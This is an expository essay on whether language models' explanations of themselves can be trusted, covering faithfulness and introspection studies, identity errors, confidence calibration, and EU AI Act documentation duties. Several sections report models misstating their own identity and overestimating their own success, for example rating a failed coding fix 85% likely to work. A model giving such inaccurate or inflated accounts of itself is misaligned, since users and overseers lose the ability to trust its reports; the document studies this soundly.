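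Some self-explanations are easier to check because they imply a prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models. Each model classified a text and then edited it slightly to change its own classification. For example, a model that had judged a film review positive might replace "delightful" with "tedious". The model then classified the edited text, and the explanation counted as faithful if the label changed.

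Larger models succeeded more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points. When the researchers told a model to identify the key evidence before making an edit, its edits were smaller and closer to what human readers had marked as important, but they changed the label less often. The prompt had made the explanations look better while making them less faithful. A company that adjusts its prompts until customers like the explanations could easily make them less faithful without noticing.

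A bank could use this method by asking its model what change would have got the applicant approved, then running the changed application. If the model still rejects it, the explanation is wrong. Approval shows only that the change would have been enough, and the model may have relied mainly on something else.

### Whether a model can look inside itself

A model's explanation of its own answer could be accurate because the model has some access to its own workings, or because it guesses well from what anyone could see. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. For example, a woman can know that she is hungry without first noticing that she is looking for food.

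*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of how easily a guess based on the text can look like introspection. In one experiment, a language model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Later work found that its answer followed the style of the sentence and not the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

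The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In support of it, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model might have done this by working through each situation and seeing what it would answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts such self-simulation as privileged access, but a model that can tell in advance that it would refuse an application doesn't necessarily know why. Song and colleagues found evidence against privileged access when they compared models' stated judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

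Another method is to change something inside the model and test whether the model can detect the change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a large model's activity. The model sometimes reported that something was unusual, and occasionally named the concept.

Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight smaller open-weight models and mixed in sham runs where nothing had changed. The models' reports distinguished the two no better than chance, scoring 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet a simple classifier that read the internal activity directly detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was present but missing from the models' answers. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after a real change. Ferrara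 limits the conclusion to models of this size and this kind of change, so Lindsey's result for a larger model may still hold.

This suggests that overseers should read a model's internal activity directly where possible, instead of relying on the model's account. To do so, a regulator would need access to the model's parameters, which most deployers of rented models don't have either.

### Training models to report on themselves

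Ferrara also fine-tuned a model to report such changes, and in a test on new examples it correctly identified all 100 real interventions and all 100 shams. Training can therefore make a model's reports depend on its internal state, at least for one narrow kind of event.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models for a task closer to explaining a decision. They first taught the models to choose between products on behalf of invented people with random preferences. One person might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data contained only the choices, not the preferences. When asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, the models were partly accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the reported and actual weights for the two models, where 1 would be perfect. Training the models on examples of accurate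 reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for subjects outside that training. It also made the models better at describing preferences that the researchers hadn't taught them.

Such training could teach a model to describe how it used to behave, because researchers collect the correct explanations from an earlier version and the model's behaviour may change while it learns them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change their answer. They penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour during training, but it still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases across three tasks. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.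 A supplier that trains a model to explain itself would need to check its explanations after each update, because an explanation that was accurate for the previous version might be wrong for the current one.

Even an accurate report may be right for the wrong reason. A model might say "I give no weight to gender" because its training data contained that sentence, and also happen to give gender no weight. If a later update changed how it treats gender, it would probably still say the same thing. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore want a report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the process it describes must help cause the report. They use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy alone, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this field. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also requires grounding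 and adds that the causal route must stay inside the model, so a model that notices something odd in its own earlier output and infers the rest does not count as introspecting.

Atkinson and colleagues used the task with invented people to build a test for grounding. Partway through training, a model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The researchers used the two stages to create 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, but only one model in each pair described its preferences accurately.

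For each model, they measured which internal components contributed to its choices and which to its reports. If choices and reports share a cause, the same components should matter for both. The average similarity, where 1 means an identical pattern, was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the inaccurate models, the processing stage that mattered most for choices came later than the one that mattered most for reports. Guo and colleagues found related evidence by copying internal activity from one run into another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it.

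An examiner could apply Atkinson and colleagues' test without knowing whether the model's report is true, or even reading it. This would help where nobody can observe the model's behaviour often enough to check the report. So far, the test works on models built for the experiment, with simple preferences over five attributes. It also distinguishes groups of models only on average, so it cannot yet certify that a particular explanation for refusing a loan came from the process that refused it.

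### What an average can support

Averages such as the NSG are suited to decisions about a system as a whole. If two models made equally good decisions, an NSG of 35% would be a good reason to prefer one to the other. A bank could also use the measure to compare prompts, or to check whether explanations got worse after an update. A regulator could ask for scores on the bank's own loan files, because the results for diabetes and moral dilemmas show that scores on one subject reveal little about another. It could also ask for separate figures for groups such as part-time workers.

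The problem is different for the refused applicant, because the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires the bank to explain the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations were highly misleading. At that rate, about 77 of every 1,000 refused applicants would get an explanation that would mislead even careful readers, and they couldn't tell this from the text. A lower average rate would reduce that number but still wouldn't identify the people affected. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where worst-case guarantees are required.

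A bank can test a model's stated reason by rerunning the decision with one fact changed, often for very little money, which it can't do with a human loan officer. It therefore has less excuse for passing on an untested reason from a model, even if, as some would argue, loan officers also give reasons that don't match how they decided and the law accepts those.

The bank should therefore treat the self-explanation as a suggestion about which facts to change when it reruns the application. It should also change facts that the explanation leaves out, especially those the law forbids it to use. Testing ten facts with 100 runs each would take 1,000 runs. Testing every pair of facts as well would add 4,500, which is still feasible for a disputed case. The bank would then give the applicant the reason that the tests supported, whether or not the model had named it.

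A self-explanation can also point to a factor that the bank's staff would not have thought to test, such as the phrasing of a cover letter. If the explanation omits that factor too, the bank may never find out about it. An honest letter to the applicant would therefore list the facts the bank tested and describe what happened when it changed them, without presenting the result as a complete account of the model's reasoning.

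## The argument that self-communication is not enough for general-purpose models

Self-communication, in which a system is the source of information about itself, includes self-explanation and self-description. A bank can check a model's stated reason for refusing an application by rerunning the application with one fact changed. It can't use this method to check the model's statements about its training data, developer or test results. Because a general-purpose model can generate fluent answers to nearly any question about itself, a company might be tempted to use those answers in place of documentation.

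### Fixed text and generated text

Suppose a company sells a phone app that does only one thing, which is to estimate from a photo whether a mole is a melanoma. Its information screen reads:

> In our tests on adults, this app missed 6 of 100 melanomas. Do not use it on children or on moles under a nail.

An employee wrote this text and checked it against the test report. The app only displays the text, and every user sees the same words. If those words are wrong, the company has made a false statement.

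Users can also give a general-purpose model a photo of a mole. If a user asks how accurately it assesses moles, the model generates an answer on the spot. Nobody has checked that answer against a test report, and there may be no report, because the developer may never have tested the model on moles. Another user who words the question differently may get a different answer.

The contrast has limits. Fixed text goes out of date when a company updates its app, and Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) note in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that even special-purpose models are hard to describe in a way users understand. A provider can also put fixed text in front of a general-purpose model, for example with a filter that answers when users ask whether they are talking to an AI. But the maker of the mole app can foresee most of what its users need to know, because they all use it for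 the same task. Users of a general-purpose model soon ask something that no fixed text covers, and the model generates the answer.

### The argument

The argument against relying on self-communication has four premises:

1. The information that people have a claim to includes facts about a model's origin, its training data, its tests and who is responsible for it.
2. A model has no dependable record of these facts. It draws on its training text, its instructions and any documents that somebody supplies.
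3. People use the model for an open-ended range of tasks, and companies that build on it alter its behaviour, so no fixed list of limits covers every use.
4. Any statement the model makes about itself is an output of the system under assessment.

The conclusion is that a general-purpose model's self-communication cannot replace information from outside the model, such as documents, logs and independent tests.

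### Whether people need facts about origin and testing

The AI Act supports the first premise. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to identify the provider and state the accuracy that deployers can expect, and it has separate documentation rules for general-purpose models. The premise requires only that some people have a claim to these facts, so it holds even if most people, such as someone who wants a recipe, only want to know whether the answer in front of them is right. A refused loan applicant needs to know which company to complain to, and an inspector looking for bias may need to examine the training data.

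In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) turned the Act's requirements into tests for language models. They could not run one of these tests, a check for toxic and biased training text, on any of their 12 models because they had no access to the training data. They could question all 12 models, but the answers would not have told them how often the training text insulted a particular group.

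### What a model can draw on

A language model's parameters contain patterns learned from text, not a record of the model's own history. Most of the training text is older than the model, so it contains many statements about earlier models from other companies. The developer can add training examples that teach the model its correct name, and whoever deploys it can put further facts in the system prompt. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models don't "know" what they are unless training teaches them.

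Some facts about a model, such as the results of tests on the finished version, do not exist until training ends. If the developer then trained the model on those results, this would produce a new model that nobody had tested. The new model might differ only slightly, but the results would strictly describe the previous version.

Models can get even their own names wrong. Li and colleagues found that 7 of 27 models misstated their identity. They also collected earlier reports, including one of GPT-4 identifying itself as GPT-3 and one of Google's Gemini-Pro identifying itself, in Chinese, as a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In the study's survey, a wrong identity damaged trust more than logical errors did, although a model that misstates its identity may still be good at tasks such as arithmetic.

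Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and attributed their identity errors to hallucination, meaning false but fluent text, rather than to one company copying another's model. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) argues that a model may also learn to identify itself as another through distillation, in which a developer trains it on a stronger model's outputs. A wrong name alone therefore doesn't show whether a company has copied anything.

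Later results are mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models gave the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its actual model name. Krishna and Jain asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, for instance within a story. The share of conversations with a plainly wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. This share fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when people ask directly, so these figures reflect deliberate pressure.

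In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 recent models "What model are you?" and collected 250 answers.

| Most specific fact the model got right | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model | 8% |
| Generation or series | 12.8% |
| Vendor or family only | 43.6% |
| None of these | 35.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini all ten times it was asked. A user who repeated the question to check would have become more certain of a wrong answer.

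Developers can evidently teach a model its family name, and errors about the name will probably keep falling. Teaching a model its exact version is harder, and the version matters more to a deployer because a known fault may affect only one version. A bank that needs to log the version should get it from the supplier's software, which has to select a model before running it.

### Uses and changes that no list covers

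The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), written by 75 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes the capabilities of general-purpose AI as "difficult to estimate reliably and define precisely". Bansal and colleagues say these models are hard to describe to users because their range of tasks is wide and keeps changing. A model may also be much better at one task than another, and its output depends on the wording of the prompt and on chance.

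Companies that build on the model add further changes. In the supermarket's recruitment tool, the language model scores each CV, and separate software then rejects everyone below 50. Suppose an applicant asks the tool's chatbot whether it rejects people, and the model answers that it only gives scores and a recruiter makes the decision. This might describe the model accurately, but it is false about the tool. Better introspection would not help, because the model never receives the cut-off rule.

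The third premise seems to prove too much, because it would rule out outside documentation as well as self-description. If no list can cover every limit of a general-purpose model, the model's provider can't write a complete list either.

The premise is correct for the model's provider, but the list becomes manageable once a company chooses a purpose. The software firm that sells the recruitment tool can test it on two-column CVs, career breaks and foreign diplomas, and publish the results. The firm will miss some faults, as the maker of the mole app will, but it has a definite task to test and real CVs to use. The premise therefore supports testing each finished system for its actual use, in addition to whatever the model's provider publishes.

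### An output of the system under assessment

A model's report about itself can be wrong for the same reason its work is wrong. If the model is poor at spotting errors in contracts, it may also miss errors in its own review of a contract and describe a bad review as thorough. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too low will also misread any weight used to test it, and nobody can detect the error without knowing the true weight from another source.

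*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A coding agent had written a one-line fix for a library website, and the researchers asked the same underlying model to estimate the chance that the fix would work. The model estimated 85% when asked for an ordinary review and 25% when told to look for problems. The second review also found that the website would still leave out the new information. The fix failed, and someone who had only the first estimate would have had no reason to doubt it.

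The fourth premise leaves open whether self-reports are true. People can reasonably rely on a smoke alarm's report of its own low battery because engineers tested the chirp against batteries whose charge they had measured separately. People can rely on a model's statements about itself in the same way, but only after somebody has checked them against independently established facts. Results on the faithfulness of self-explanations suggest that many would fail such a check.

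### Supplying the documents to the model

A provider could write the documentation and have the model relay it. This deals with much of the second premise, because the model would no longer have to depend on old training text. It would also be convenient, since an applicant could ask in her own language whether two columns are a problem instead of searching a manual.

A model that passes on information from its provider can still distort it. Suppose the documentation states that the firm tested the recruitment tool on English and German CVs. An applicant asks whether it can read her Polish CV, and the model answers that it reads Polish very well. That may be true, but nobody has tested whether the tool scores Polish CVs fairly. A careful reader of the documentation would have noticed that gap.

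The firm can reduce such errors by showing the relevant passage beside each answer and having the chatbot refer the question to a person when there is none. It can also test the chatbot with 200 questions that the documentation answers. If the chatbot gets 190 right, the firm knows that it answers about one in 20 questions of that kind wrongly or not at all.

This is a good reason to let models talk about themselves, but it doesn't refute the argument. The information came from outside the model, and people need access to the original to check what the model relays.

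### Asking the model how sure it is

Another objection is that a model can show users its limits by giving a confidence level with each answer, which a manual can't do because it covers answers only in general. If answers marked "90% sure" are right nine times in ten, a user knows how far to rely on each one without a list of limits.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

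ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap in the group)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, where 0 would be perfect.

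In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that the result depends on how the answers are grouped. If 65% of the answers in the second group had been correct, its gap would still be 0.05 and the ECE still 0.11. But a tester who put all 100 answers into a single group would compare an average confidence of 78% with 71% correct answers and report an ECE of 0.07, because the first group's overconfidence and the second group's underconfidence would partly cancel out.

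A model can also have a low ECE without helping users decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% confidence has an ECE of 0. AUROC separately measures the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5, and separating right from wrong answers perfectly scores 1.

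### Calibration as a test for the AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the Act require that deployers and overseers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. Guldimann and colleagues measured what they call interpretability by testing calibration, or whether the model's confidence is reliable. They chose this test because they found that most methods for examining a large model's internal workings did not scale well enough for realistic use.

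In one test, the model answers a trivia question and then, in a second prompt, assesses whether its answer was correct. In the other, it picks a film title to match a row of emojis, and the researchers use the probabilities it computes for the options instead of asking for its confidence. They calculate the expected calibration error for each test and convert it to a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Among the 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 0.98, and Qwen1.5-72B the lowest, 0.61. A model's scores on the two tests can differ a lot, as Qwen scored 0.79 on trivia and 0.43 on films.

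A loan officer can use calibration to judge how often a score is right, but not why this applicant received it. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration does not cover all of interpretability, and they did not measure explainability because they found no adequate tool. In March 2026, the page for *COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, still listed only the two calibration tests under interpretability, though the project was updating its test suite.

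A good score on trivia is also weak evidence about loans, where a bank can measure calibration only for the applicants it accepted.

### How well models predict their own success

The best evidence for the confidence objection comes from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were deliberately unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models were graded on the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, though this was only one person, who had a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from about 0.07 to 0.34.

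Results are much worse for long, multi-step tasks. Kaddour and colleagues had three models estimate whether finished solutions to 100 coding tasks would work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then try to settle them. The main analysis included 87 of them.

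| Model | Task | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Coding | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model settled nine open conjectures, but its own forecasts implied it would settle about 54, and its expected calibration error was 0.513. The forecasts were still useful for deciding which problems to try first, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model had picked only problems it thought it could solve, which probably made its overconfidence look worse than it would on an ordinary mix of problems.

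Users can't correct for a model's overconfidence by subtracting a standard amount, because the error varies by model and project. *AgentTime* (2026) compared coding agents' estimates of their own scores with results on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own by more than 10 points. Yet on one project, both newer models guessed around 70% when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models acting as agents in a physical environment judged their success more accurately after a task than before it, but still generally overestimated it.

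One reason a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated is that it is generated text. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. If so, anyone who wants calibrated figures has to correct the stated confidence using something outside the model.

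Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match real outcomes, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The adjustment changed the estimates but not their order, and the model's AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates are probably close to the average success rate of 35%. They are no longer misleading, but they are little help in finding the solutions that will fail.

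Feedback can also come during use. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models could complete about half of them. After a few results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Even the models that improved needed somebody to tell them which attempts had failed.

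### Human experts also vouch for themselves

Patients who ask a surgeon how many hips she has replaced and how the operations went usually believe her answer. Expecting more of a model might seem unfair, particularly since people are not very good at judging themselves. Barkan and colleagues cite research by Cash and colleagues in which models typically predicted their own performance on tasks such as trivia questions about as accurately as people predicted theirs, or better.

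But patients have more than the surgeon's word to rely on. A medical board has examined her, her hospital has records of her operations, and she can lose her licence for lying about them. Her answer is more credible because she knows someone could check it. She also took part in her own training and can remember much of it, while a model can repeat only what its training text, instructions or documents contain about its origins. A model has no licence to lose, so if its answer is false, a regulator has to pursue the company responsible and needs another source to identify that company.

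The comparison therefore supports the argument, because hospitals treat a surgeon's account of herself as an addition to her records and would not employ her if she offered only the account.

### What follows and what does not

The four premises support the conclusion that self-communication cannot replace outside information about a general-purpose model, but not the stronger claim that self-communication is worthless. In the experiment with conjectures, the model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose the ones the model ranked highest, even though the chances it gave them were far too high.

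A bank could use confidence similarly by having loan officers review the model's least confident recommendations first. Before doing so, it should check on past loans that the model makes more mistakes when its confidence is low. It should also review a random sample of the confident recommendations, because otherwise it would miss the errors the model makes with high confidence.

If a future model predicted its own mistakes almost perfectly, people could reasonably rely on its warnings and check fewer of its answers. But they would know it had this ability only if someone had compared its predictions with real outcomes, and someone would have to repeat the comparison when the provider changed the model or a company used it for a new task.

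## Documentation of general-purpose models by their providers

A model is not a reliable source of facts about its own training and testing, so the AI Act requires its provider to document them. Authorities can request most of this documentation, companies that build on the model get a shorter version, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

### What providers must write down

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the main rule. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

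- write technical documentation, covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office and national authorities on request
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have opted out of having their work mined for data
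- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties. If the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model are all public, the provider has to produce only the copyright policy and the public summary. A software firm that builds on such a model can examine and test it freely, but no one is required to tell the firm about the model's weaknesses.

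Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. According to the *Annex XI* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the documentation for authorities covers the model's tasks, architecture and number of parameters, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and amount of the data, and the computation and energy used. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page has a shorter, more practical list for downstream providers. It includes input and output formats, the licence, the tools needed to build the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data, but not test results or known weaknesses.

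Article 53 requires more than the items listed in Annex XII. The information must also give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A provider that supplied every listed item but did not disclose a serious fault would comply with the annex but probably breach the article.

Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because the Act treats these models as a "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that one route into this class is for a model to match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page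 sets out. Under *Article 55*, it must also:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluations, including their results and the method for identifying limitations. Article 53 requires every provider to include evaluation results in its documentation, but Annex XI spells them out only for models with systemic risk. This untidy drafting gives providers of other models some room to argue that a brief mention is enough.

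### The Code of Practice and its form

The Act doesn't specify how detailed the documentation has to be. Much of the practical detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its section on documentation is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), cited here under the names of the chair and vice-chair of the group that wrote it. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, though signing is not conclusive proof, and those that don't sign have to show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

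Signatories promise to complete the documentation before they release a model in the EU, to update it, and to keep old versions for ten years after the release. They also promise to give downstream providers the parts intended for them without being asked. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, signatories promise to provide it, normally within 14 days and subject to trade secret protection.

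The chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, whose tick boxes show who should receive each item. The table combines the form with the public summary of training content.

| Information | AI Office, on request | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the provider and the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and use policy | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | Not required |
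| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | No | One of three broad ranges for each kind of data |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | No | General characteristics only |
| Checks for bias in the data | Yes | No | Not required |
| Computation and energy used in training | Yes | No | Not required |
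| Evaluation results | Yes, but the form has no field for them | No field | Not required |

National authorities receive nearly the same information as the AI Office, but with less precise figures for some items. Both must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary at the time, so neither can simply request the whole file. Recipients must keep the information confidential.

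In places, the form provides less information than the law calls for. Annex XII lists the number of parameters among the information for downstream providers, but the form gives them only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. A more important gap is that the form has no field for evaluation results. Signatories with systemic-risk models report these under the Code's separate chapter on safety and security, but a provider of any other model could complete the whole form without recording any test scores.

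The recommended length is about 20 words for the architecture and 200 for the scope of the data, including its subjects, regions and languages. Two hundred words are enough to name forty languages but not to describe how well the data covers each one.

### The public summary of training content

All providers of general-purpose models, including free and open-source ones, must publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes three sections: general information about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and the steps taken on copyright and illegal content.

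The level of detail providers must give about their training data depends on its source. They must name large public datasets. For material they collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while smaller companies must list the top 5% or the top 1,000. They have to say much less about data they licensed, since the rights holders already know about the deal, and they must name other private datasets only if these are publicly known. If they trained on the output of another company's model that is on the market, they must name that model.

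A newspaper can check the summary to see whether its website was a major source, but a photographer with a small site probably won't find it listed. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary. The summary doesn't show whether the model was trained on a particular article or picture, and the exact mix of sources stays secret.

The Commission also hopes that downstream providers will use the summary to judge how diverse the data is, including in language and culture. Counting the listed domains that end in .lv or .pl might give them a rough idea, but a Latvian shop's website may be in English. The amount of training data in a language also doesn't reliably predict how well a model reads it, so a domain count is a poor substitute for testing the model in that language.

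### How a known weakness gets lost

Suppose a provider tests its model's reading comprehension in 20 languages. The model answers 90% of the questions correctly in 19 of them and 70% in Latvian. A software firm uses the model in its recruitment tool, a supermarket chain in Riga buys the tool, and an applicant sends in a CV in Latvian.

If a model scores 90% on reading comprehension in 19 languages and 70% in Latvian, its provider could report only the average, "89% across 20 languages", which is true but hides the weak result in Latvian. The provider might also never have discovered the weakness, because Article 53 doesn't require a test in Latvian. Article 55 probably doesn't either, because weak reading comprehension in one language is not an obvious systemic risk.

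Even if the provider does know, the form doesn't pass that information on to downstream providers. Its field for languages covers the training data rather than the model's performance, and downstream providers don't receive that field. The software firm has a good claim to the test result under the wording about capabilities and limitations, and a signatory should answer its question within about 14 days, but the firm has to think to ask. A general question about languages may get the answer "20 supported languages", and a firm that wrote its tool for the German market may not ask at all until it has a customer in Riga.

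Even if the firm asks and learns about the 70%, it can't tell the supermarket anything useful, because a recruiter can't convert a comprehension score into a judgement about a CV. The firm has to translate 200 CVs into Latvian and run both versions through its tool. If the Latvian versions score nine points lower on average, the firm has a warning that a recruiter can act on. From December 2027, a fault like this belongs in the instructions for use. Until then, the supermarket depends on its contract and the firm's honesty.

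The supermarket may have the warning and still not use it. The manual is in the head office, and the manager in Riga sees only a list of scores with everyone below 50 removed. An applicant whose CV would have scored 54 in English gets 45 in Latvian and is rejected. The duty to inform her covers only the fact that the system was used. If she asks for an explanation, she may hear that the tool gave her limited credit for warehouse experience. That could be accurate, but she wouldn't learn that the tool had partly misread her description of it.

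Better forms can solve only part of the problem. Each company has to turn what it knows into information relevant to the next company's task, which takes testing as well as paperwork. The link between the model provider and the software firm is the easiest to fix, because the provider already has the number and needs only one more field on the form, for test results by language, to pass it on.

The fact can also become outdated. If the provider releases a new version that reads Latvian well, the warning in last year's manual will make recruiters distrust reliable scores until the software firm repeats its test.

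### Signatories and enforcement

Most of the large Western developers have signed the Code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked 13 companies in late 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed in full and xAI in part. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed. These five still have to obey Article 53 if they offer their models in the EU.

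The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year that they applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives the date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December. He had found the Office very cooperative before August, and he reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

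*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three channels that the Commission opened alongside its new powers. Members of the public can complain, people who work with AI providers can report violations confidentially, and downstream providers can report a model provider whose documentation falls short. The software firm in the example could use the third channel if the model's provider refused to discuss Latvian, but it might hesitate because it depends on that provider for its product.

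### What companies publish

Most of the documentation under Article 53 is confidential, so outsiders can't assess its quality. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they choose to publish, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computation, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects.

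Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

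| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Better-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The top three sell mainly to businesses, which are more likely to ask what is in a model before they build on it.

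The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because the Index changed between the two editions. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and the researchers made several others stricter. Fewer companies wrote their own reports, which tends to lower scores, and some low scorers were in the Index for the first time. Part of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and the changed criteria probably don't explain all of that drop. It is safer to conclude that disclosure was poor in 2025 than that it worsened by 17 points.

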